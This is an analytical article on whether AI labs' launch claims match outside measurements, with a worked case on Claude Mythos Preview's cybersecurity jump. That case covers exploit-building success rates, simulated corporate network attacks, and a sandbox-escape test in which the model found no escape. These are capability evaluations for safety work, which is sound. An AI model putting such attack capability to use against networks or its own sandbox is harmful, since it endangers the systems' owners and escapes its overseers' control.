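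The dispute matters more for models after Mythos Preview than for the bend itself. In February, Anthropic's researchers said that Opus 4.6 made them 2.5 times as productive on average. Even if they were right, the speed-up was only about 1.4 times by Greenblatt's conversion, which is less than the lowest ratio Anthropic measured. AI assistance may have contributed to the bend, but it probably doesn't explain most of it.

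A larger training run is a more likely cause. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A company can move ahead of its trend once by spending unusually heavily, but it can't keep increasing model size at that rate. Mowshowitz also thinks Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend line because of its extra size, since Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on it.

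### How the comparison can make the jump

A model's gain over its predecessor depends heavily on how long the company waited to release it. If a company's models improve at a constant 13.6 points a year, a model released two months after its predecessor gains 2.3 points, and one released after twelve months gains 13.6. The second launch looks six times as impressive, though the rate of improvement is the same.

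GPT-5 scored 150 on the public index, almost 24 points more than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and 2.5 points more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. A launch post could accurately cite either comparison. The frontier line predicts a score of 150.1 for GPT-5's release date, so GPT-5 was on trend.

Calculating a rate from two releases a short time apart can mislead in the other direction. Fable 5 scored 4.8 points more than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released twelve days earlier. Anthropic was releasing two sizes of model side by side, so the difference mainly shows how much the larger size added to the score. Treating it as a rate of progress would imply that the index rises by more than 140 points a year.

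Release dates add another error, because companies finish models before they release them. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks the date when staff got access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. A delay that is the same for every model shifts the whole trend line without changing how far each model is from it. But if one model's delay is a month longer than usual, using its release date understates its lead over the trend by a month. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than its other models.

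For customers, the adjustment goes the other way, because most of them could not use a model of Mythos Preview's class until Fable 5 came out on June 9. By then the earlier trend line had risen 2.3 points, so the same score would have been 3.5 points above it, or about three months ahead. The date the company finished a model is the right one for measuring the pace of research, and the general release date is right for measuring what the public can do. Either way, the earlier models have to be dated by the same rule.

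### Step or acceleration?

The sixth part of the test uses the models that followed Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were on the earlier trend line, but they are weak evidence about the largest models because they were smaller and did not raise Anthropic's best score. Mythos 5, released nine weeks after Mythos Preview, is a fairer comparison.

In the June system card, Anthropic scored Mythos 5 at 161.3 on the AECI and, after updating the index, rescored Mythos Preview at 158.9. A gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks is 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old rate, so Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic interpreted this as a step, with the old trend "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump". METR's preliminary tests were also consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance.

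The slopes from the earlier ratio test predict different scores for Mythos 5. If progress had continued at 67.4 points a year, Mythos 5 would have scored about 170.5, well above its 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4. At 28.8 points a year, it would have scored 163.9, inside the interval. Mythos 5's score is therefore strong evidence against the fourfold acceleration but not against a near doubling.

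Anthropic scored Opus 5, released in late July, at 162.1, with an interval of 158.0 to 167.3, and could not distinguish it from Mythos 5. Continuing from Mythos Preview at the old rate predicts 162.9, while nearly doubling the rate predicts 167.4, just outside the interval. This again favours a step over a faster rate, although Mythos Preview's own score is uncertain by several points, so both predictions are uncertain too. Opus 5 was also the first model of the smaller Opus class to rise above the old line, and Anthropic called the overall picture "not conclusive". In September Anthropic still described the effect of Mythos 5.1 on its research pace as "in line with current trends", but in November METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up with unreleased models included.

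### Has the whole field sped up?

Epoch AI has looked for accelerations across the field rather than at one company. Its first analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 had set a record on the ECI. Epoch fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, and kept the one that left the smallest squared errors, April 8, 2024. At that date the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points per year, an increase of 85%, which Epoch rounds to 90%.

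Two lines can always fit the data at least as well as one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the trend changed. Epoch compared the two models using AIC and BIC, standard criteria that add a penalty for each extra number a model estimates. Lower values are better.

| | One line | Two lines | Strength of evidence for two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 | 13.5 to 1 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 | 5.7 to 1 |

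The ratio in the last column is *e* raised to half the difference between the two values. Epoch also drew 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models. The two lines scored better in 90% of them by AIC and in about 80% by BIC.

The evidence for a speed-up is fairly good, but the speed-up's size and date are much less certain. Epoch's 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and its interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Trying thousands of dates also makes it more likely that one fits well by chance, and the penalties don't fully account for this. Epoch did not test a smooth curve either, so progress might have been speeding up gradually with no break.

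Epoch AI's April 2026 report addressed that gap by comparing eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Epoch fitted each curve to the scores of models available up to a certain date, measured its prediction errors over the next six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. A curve that bends to match every past score does badly on this test if the bends were noise. Epoch chose the six-month period in advance and checked whether the most accurate curve changed when it dropped individual models or short stretches of data.

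When companies release models more often, the record rises in smaller and more frequent steps, which can look like faster progress. Epoch's main conclusions also held in one version of the analysis that adjusted for this. It drew a straight line between each record and the next and used a value for every day, so that months with many releases counted no more than months with few.

Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly bending curves predicted almost as well, so the data can't show whether the new rate is stable or still rising. The measures also cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies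 can easily train their models.

When Epoch updated the ECI analysis in September, it found that reasoning models gained 14 points a year and other models gained 6. The contrast is sharper than in the first analysis partly because the update no longer requires the two trend lines to meet. If the lines must meet, any sudden rise has to be shown as a change of slope.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises the possibility that the 2024 acceleration on both the ECI and METR's time horizon is a shared measurement artefact. Benchmark designers choose tasks in response to what current models can do, so agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones would be. But this doesn't explain why the acceleration coincided with a new kind of model. That timing is easier to explain if reasoning training really did improve performance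 on the kinds of tasks both measures use.

The public index showed no further acceleration through the summer of 2026. Fable 5's score of 162.5 was still the record in mid-August, when the frontier line had reached 164.5, so the best public model was almost two months behind trend. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page now lists a best score of 173, about four points above the 169 that the September line predicts for early December. Recalculating the index may account for about one of those points, since Opus 4.7's own score has risen from 155.9 to 157. The other three put the leader at least two and a half months ahead of trend, but its score is still within the 90% interval of 165 to 175 that Epoch's method gives for the next record.

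## Compare the laboratory's figures with outside tests

Most scores available on launch day come from the company selling the model, so the next step is to check whether outside testers get the same results. They often do. AutomationBench, created by the software company Zapier, tests models on office workflows in simulated business applications. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists scores of 41.4% for Astra, 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 26.9% for Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis ran 657 tasks from a private test set and found that the same three models fully completed 41.6%, 32.1% and 28.3% of them.

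Artificial Analysis also published a score of 68.5% for Astra on those tasks. This is 27 points higher than OpenAI's 41.4% because Artificial Analysis's main measure gives partial credit for unfinished workflows. Both figures are accurate. Many gaps between laboratories' figures and those of outside testers have a similar cause, which readers can often find in the footnotes of the launch post.

### Thinking time, question sets and model versions

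OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, four months before releasing it. One of the main results came from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two human testers scored 97% and 98% on the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. After the release in April 2025, the foundation tested o3 again and got 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

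The released model spent less computation on each puzzle than the December model, and OpenAI had also tuned it for use in products. The scores alone can't separate the effects of these two changes. The effect of reasoning effort is easier to see in a single later model. Artificial Analysis scores GPT-6 Astra at 43 with low effort, 52 with medium and 57 with the maximum on version 5 of its Intelligence Index. OpenAI's launch page gives the best score at any effort setting, but customers may be paying for a different setting.

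o3's score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems, caused a bigger dispute. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% in OpenAI's December demonstration, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%. Epoch tested the released o3 in April and got about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation or better software around the model. The questions were different too, since OpenAI's result came from an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch's from a newer set of 290.

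The 15-point gap between OpenAI's score for o3 and Epoch's is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 7 points. OpenAI's December chart had also shown a lower score, close to Epoch's, so the company hadn't concealed that the result depended on the settings, but people remembered the higher number. Even at 10%, o3 scored at least five times as high as the earlier models. OpenAI was right that the gain was large, though it was much smaller than the announcement suggested.

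OpenAI had also paid for the development of FrontierMath. Fortune reports that OpenAI apparently told Epoch not to disclose this until it unveiled o3. Many of the academics who contributed problems didn't know about the funding, according to GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025). Epoch still published the lower score, but the funding is a reason to find out who paid for a test before calling it independent.

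Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the best-known case of a company advertising one version of a model and releasing another. Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. Meta announced a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. Meta denied artificially boosting its results, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*).

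Epoch AI's index shows roughly how misleading second place was. It puts the released Maverick at 133.0, level with a DeepSeek model from the previous December and 11.6 points behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about ten months at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. Some of the difference between the Arena and the index arises because the Arena measures which answers people like, not general capability, but the released version did far worse on the Arena too.

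Companies still mix scores from different model versions, though they usually label them. In the launch table on Anthropic's November 2026 *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the Fable 5.2 column includes two cybersecurity scores that belong to Mythos 5.2, the restricted version. Those cells are labeled, but someone who reads only the column heading would credit the public model with abilities that its safeguards block.

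### Software around the model

A model taking a long test needs software, which developers call a harness, to pass it each question, store its notes and give it tools. The harness had an unusually large effect when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark puts models in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and compares the number of actions they need with the number people need.

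ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only whatever notes the model writes. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
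|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without it at maximum effort. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

OpenAI's launch table compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison, with both models on the standard harness, is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. TNW had repeated the mismatched comparison in its own launch coverage. It also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level using a harness built by Nvidia. A near-perfect score on this test is therefore weak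 evidence that Astra is better than its rivals.

OpenAI had measured the effect on Sol five weeks earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. These games seem easier than the ones in the main test, so the 38.3% can't simply replace the 7.8%. But the increase suggests that Sol would also have scored much higher with the adapter.

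OpenAI argues that its settings are the right ones because ChatGPT and its coding product use them. ARC Prize wants an identical harness for every model, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it. OpenAI's choice is reasonable for predicting what customers will get. Measuring how much a new model has improved requires testing the old and new models with the same harness, whichever one it is. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, labeled, and it called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" after seeing both.

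Retries can change a comparison too. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra leads by 32 points when both models get one attempt, but by only 19 if Sol gets four attempts and Astra gets one.

The SRE-Bench figures also show that retries aren't independent. If Sol had the same 55.9% chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would solve 96% of them within four attempts. It solved far fewer, presumably because some tasks were beyond it however often it tried. So an outside tester who knows only the score for several attempts can't calculate the score for one.

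### Old flaws and new ones

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions or answers during training, a problem that researchers call contamination. OpenAI checked for contamination when it launched Astra. Without safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of turning known software flaws into attacks, and Sol scored 78.5%. People had written publicly about such flaws, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and Sol scored 5.5%.

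The lower scores may reflect the difficulty of exploiting the newer flaws as well as contamination. They still strengthen the claim that Astra improved on Sol. Astra reached the maximum on the old test, so its score could be only about 1.3 times Sol's. On the new flaws, it scored seven times as high. According to Forlini, OpenAI at one point listed Sol at 11.5%, using a reasoning level that it didn't sell. Astra's score would be only about 3.4 times that figure.

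OpenAI built and ran this test, so outsiders have to trust its account. Independent testers usually deal with contamination by keeping questions private. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts record scores only on question sets it doesn't publish. The day after Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private material in its index to 40%, explicitly to make the index harder to game.

### When a weaker model answers

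Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks", but the model's safeguards made this claim hard to check. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that filters checked whether each request involved subjects such as cybersecurity or biology. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests. Testers using the API, which connects outside software to the model, got a refusal unless they had set up a retry with Opus 4.8.

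Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, the second highest Vals had recorded. When Vals counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th. Neither score measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science, because the first includes another model's answers and the second includes many questions Fable 5 never attempted. Each does reflect what some customers would get. The scoring method made little difference to Vals's overall index, because few of its questions were on sensitive subjects.

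On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks with checkable results, Fable 5 did much better than Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous public model, but slightly worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Of the tasks that Fable 5 handled on its own, it passed 22.8%, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5. When the tasks that the safeguards diverted are included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%.

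Anthropic also required users to let it keep their requests for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 at launch because that requirement would have exposed its private puzzles. A safety policy can therefore reduce outside evidence as well as change the scores.

The same difficulty affected launches that autumn. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested new models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Fable 5.2 16.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon 10.9% and 10.1%. Safety filters lowered Astra's and Fable's scores, so Kan and colleagues also published a ranking without cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Neon scored highest in biology, which they attribute to its rivals refusing more often. They consider both rankings defensible,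 but the narrower one is better for judging whether capability has jumped, and the full one for judging a product.

### Choosing what to print

Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work in 44 occupations. Elo scores are based on head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis adapted the test from a dataset created by OpenAI. It also found that Astra took about half as many turns per task as Sol. The launch page has a section headed "A step change in professional work", but it doesn't include a GDPval result.

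OpenAI's own table shows that Astra, billed as "the world's most intelligent" model, trailed Fable 5.1 on some measures. On Artificial Analysis's index, Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Fable 5.1 65.7. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Astra was almost eight points behind Fable 5.1.

Outside testers also choose their benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis changed its selection twice in the week after the launch. On the old version of the index, Astra was practically level with Sol. On the version published the next day it was 4 points ahead, and on the one after that, 6 points ahead and tied with Fable 5.1. The new versions are harder, so they probably show real differences better, and Artificial Analysis had been planning the changes for months. Still, all three comparisons came from the same respected tester within days of each other, and a writer could have cited any of them.

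Companies sometimes change their figures after publication. Forlini compared copies of the Astra launch post archived on the day it was published. Astra's reported rate on OpenAI's internal test of made-up claims changed from 4.2% to 2% and later back, while Sol's changed from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Fable 5.1's reported score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath changed from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and is now 87.8% again.

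The FrontierMath scores on the page are all close to multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test of 41 problems. If so, Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points was a difference of four problems. OpenAI told Forlini that results often vary by a few percentage points between runs and settings, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious because a company can rerun tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. They also found that the system card didn't give the number of questions in the internal test.

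Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, wasn't surprised by the late changes, but he wants companies to say what they changed whenever they revise a score. Until they do, anyone checking a launch claim should save a dated copy of the page.

### GPT-5, an ordinary advance with a famous name

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and called it "a significant leap in intelligence". Many users were disappointed. ChatGPT had begun choosing automatically between a quick model and a slower reasoning model. Altman said a fault in this switch had made GPT-5 seem less capable on its first day. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, which many people liked, and restored it for paying customers within days. Some commentators took the launch as a sign that AI progress was slowing.

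Epoch's scores don't support that conclusion. GPT-5's lead over the original GPT-4 was equal to about 20 months of progress at the recent pace of frontier models, but OpenAI had already released most of that improvement in models with other names.

| Model | Release | ECI score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 2.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 13.9 |
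| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |

More than half of the gain came with o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, and GPT-5 itself contributed about a tenth. People who had been paying for o3-pro waited two months and got roughly two months' worth of ordinary progress. Those who had used only GPT-4o could gain 21 points, but only when ChatGPT sent the question to the reasoning model.

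The answer also depends on which trend people had in mind. Extending the slower trend, for models without reasoning training, to August 2025 gives a score of about 138. GPT-5 scored almost 12 points higher, which put it nearly two years ahead of that trend. It was on trend for reasoning models, which had broken from the slower trend eleven months earlier.

GPT-4's reputation made the comparison harder. No model beat GPT-4's score on the index for almost a year, a run that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record. GPT-5 led for two months before OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro passed it. People have little time to notice a lead that short, even if progress is faster than before.

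OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 was better than its earlier models was probably true, though GPT-5's lead over o3-pro was within the margin of error. GPT-5 was also the best public model on general capability, about three points ahead of xAI's Grok 4. Altman's more specific claim that it was the best in the world at coding is harder to confirm. Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* gives GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of changes to real software, as 74.9%. OpenAI had left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they didn't work on its systems. If GPT-5 had failed all of those, its score would have been 71.5%. Anthropic had just reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on the full set, so the missing tasks could have changed which model came first.

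### Flagship launches from August 2025 to November 2026

The table covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It includes the first release in each flagship line under a new whole version number, and each company's newest flagship at the end of November 2026. Claude Mythos Preview is included as the first model in its line. The outside figures come from tests of the model at or soon after launch, but the ECI scores are from Epoch's September 2026 recalculation, which may have changed them slightly. An earlier estimate for Gemini 3 Pro was 154.0, almost a point higher than the score here. Three rows give only outside results, with no verdict on the company's wording.

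| Model and date | Launch phrase | Comparison implied | Laboratory's figure | Outside figure | Did the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | "a significant leap in intelligence" | Maker's earlier models | 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified | ECI 150.0; o3-pro 147.5; trend 150.1 | Probably, as better than the last model; not as above the trend |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Leads several popular leaderboards (paraphrase) | Other public models | Leaderboard ranks | ECI 153.1; GPT-5 Pro 150.3; trend 154.1 | Yes, as best public model, for about three weeks |
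| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | "striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks" | Maker's last model | 5.8 AECI points above Anthropic's own trend | METR time horizon of at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) | No adequate outside data on the size of the gain |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks" | Other public models | AECI 161.3 for Mythos 5, the same model with fewer limits | ECI 162.5; GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 | Narrowly, as best public model overall; not on Agents' Last Exam |
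| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | "comparable to" Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Maker's earlier models | AECI 162.1 | ECI 161.6; Fable 5 162.5 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" | Other public models | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% with the standard harness; tied with Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index | Yes, as better than Sol; only a tie as most intelligent; alignment not judged |
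| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Not judged | | | 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3 | No verdict |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | "setting a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences" | Other public models | 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0; Opus 5.5 45.5% | 16.4% on GDPx; earlier leader 12% | Yes, overall, for about a week; no adequate outside data for each field |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Not judged | | | 19.3% on GDPx, first place | No verdict |
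| Gemini 4 Neon, November 2026 | Not judged | | | 10.1% on GDPx, sixth place | No verdict |

The result for Gemini 4 Argon comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page. The score was little help in ranking the model, because OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.1 Sol had already reached 96.4% when Argon was released.

Laboratories' claims to have the best public model were often true, but not for long. Between GPT-5 and Fable 5, a record on Epoch's index (ECI) lasted 44 days on average. At that pace, some laboratory can truthfully announce the world's best model every month or two without any jump in capability. Four models in the table have an ECI score, and none was more than about half a point above the field's trend.

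Small leads also depend on who measures them and when. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 had taken first place on the ECI by one point, 161 to 160, which is well within the margin of error. The claim for Opus 5 is more modest and easier to accept. Its ECI score is similar, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it came within half a point of Fable 5 on Cursor's coding benchmark at less than half the cost per task.

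The table can't show how often laboratories exaggerate, because it has only seven verdicts and new whole-number versions tend to come with the grandest language. The rule leaves out releases such as Fable 5.1, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes as an improvement on Fable 5 in coding and knowledge work. That claim seems fair, since Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 53 points and Fable 5 50. Including more such releases would probably raise the share of claims that held up. The table also can't rank the three companies by honesty, because it has only one verdict for Google and two for OpenAI, and the companies made different kinds of claims.

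Measuring exaggeration in the scores themselves would require many pairs of results on the same test, one from a company and one from an outsider. The Astra launch provides four such pairs on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that models carry out by typing commands.

| Model | OpenAI's launch page | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% |
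| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 39.9% |

OpenAI reported lower scores for its own models than the outside tester Artificial Analysis did, and higher scores for its rival's models. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points in OpenAI's results and by 7.1 points in Artificial Analysis's. In November, Anthropic also reported a higher score for Astra on a related science benchmark than OpenAI had, 68.1% compared with 64.6%. These are only a few results, and one task on Terminal-Bench is worth 1.5 points, but deliberate inflation would produce the opposite pattern.

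## A worked case: the cybersecurity "leap" of Claude Mythos Preview

One launch claim has enough evidence, from enough different testers, to go through the whole procedure. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced "a leap in these cyber skills", meaning the ability to find software vulnerabilities and work out ways to exploit them.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic claimed a "step-change" in two cybersecurity skills: finding flaws and building exploits that use them. A defender can start repairing a flaw as soon as somebody finds it, but an attacker also needs an exploit.

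Carlini and colleagues recall that in March Anthropic had called its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and that the model's success rate at building exploits on its own was close to zero. This left more room for a jump in exploiting flaws than in finding them, so claims about the two skills need separate tests.

### What Anthropic measured

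The most dramatic number at launch came from a test on Mozilla's Firefox browser. Anthropic asked its models to turn flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. If the 181 successes come from the formal version of the test, which has 250 attempts, the success rate rose from under 1% to 72%.

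All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates this contrast. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps that must all go right. Success rates of 0.7% and 72% would mean that the models got each step right about 61% and 97% of the time. With thirty steps, the figures would be 85% and 99%. These step counts are hypothetical, but the error rate per step falls more than tenfold in both cases, so the jump is not just an artifact of the scoring.

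Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Overall, it could use four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops an attack on one web page from spreading to the rest of the computer, so a success was not yet a working attack on a real user.

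Another internal test covers both skills. Anthropic ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-level severity scale.

| Worst crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Level 5, full control of the program | 0 | 10 |

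Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many mild crashes, each a sign of a flaw, as the older models did. It also took full control ten times, which they never did. This suggests that it was moderately better at finding flaws and much better at exploiting them. However, it cost about five times as much to use as Opus 4.6, so the same money would have paid for about five Opus 4.6 runs from every starting point. Repeated runs tend to hit some of the same flaws, and how much of the twofold gap would have remained at equal spending can't be determined from Anthropic's figures.

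Older public tests were less useful because the model's scores were already close to the maximum. Anthropic ran 35 of the hacking puzzles in Cybench ten times each, and the model solved them every time.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to break into a self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, moving from one machine to the next.

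Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI described this as "continued improvement" and found the larger change on a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step corporate network attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

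Ten attempts is a small sample. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and finished three of the twenty, there would be an 11% chance that all three were Mythos Preview's. The average number of steps completed is better evidence because it includes partial progress, and it suggests a substantial gain but not a sudden new ability.

AISI's network was also an easy target. The model started with access to it, faced no active defenders or defensive software, and incurred no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. In another outside test, described in the system card, it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

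These results came from an early version of the model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, the same as the early Mythos Preview, and never finished Cooling Tower. The six-to-three lead on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since if two equally good models had nine successes between them, Mythos Preview would do at least that well about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes luck a less likely explanation.

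AISI also estimates an 80% time horizon for hacking. In November 2025, it put the doubling time of this horizon at 8 months, and by February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then both well above the faster trend. It is unclear how far above, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Mythos Preview's size could explain a one-time jump at Anthropic, but not why an OpenAI model also beat the trend within about a month.

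### Seven months ahead, or less than one?

Two analyses estimated the jump in months and reached very different answers. In early May, *How good is Mythos?* pooled the public hacking results and estimated that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of trend. In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a hacking version of its capabilities index, the Cyber-ECI, and put the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025.

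| | *How good is Mythos?* | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main tests | AISI's challenges and range, CyberGym, Microsoft's CTI-REALM | These and newer tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym |
| Method | Separate trend for each test, then the median | One scale fitted to all the tests |
| Mythos Preview, months ahead | 0.75 (90th percentile 2.6) | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) |
| GPT-5.5, months ahead | 1.36 (90th percentile 4.8) | 3 (90% interval 1 to 5) |

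The estimates for GPT-5.5 are compatible, but the ranges for Mythos Preview are nearly half a month apart at their closest. Statistical noise is therefore a poor explanation for this gap, and so is the general method, which would probably have affected both models.

Part of the gap comes from testing different versions of Mythos Preview. The AISI and Microsoft results available in early May were for the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, so people who said the two models were level were right about the version they had results for. Epoch had scores for the stronger April version, which Anthropic gave to its partners.

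CyberGym accounts for more of the disagreement. In this test, the model gets a description of a known flaw in a real program and has to trigger it. *How good is Mythos?* treats the test as unsaturated. It considers the results the strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly on trend, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch suspects that the test is essentially saturated. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague, and the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. According to Anthropic, frontier models crash the program in at least 95% of cases when any flaw counts.

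If the highest achievable score on CyberGym is 100%, a lead of 1.3 percentage points is a difference of 0.09 in log-odds. If it is 85%, the difference in log-odds is about six times as large. The close scores therefore don't rule out a big difference between the models.

Microsoft's test, CTI-REALM, has a different limitation. In it, models write rules for detecting attacks, which helps defenders but does not involve finding flaws or building exploits. Mythos Preview's on-trend result there lowers a pooled estimate of hacking ability without contradicting Anthropic's claim. Taking the median across tests also limits the influence of any single test that shows a large jump.

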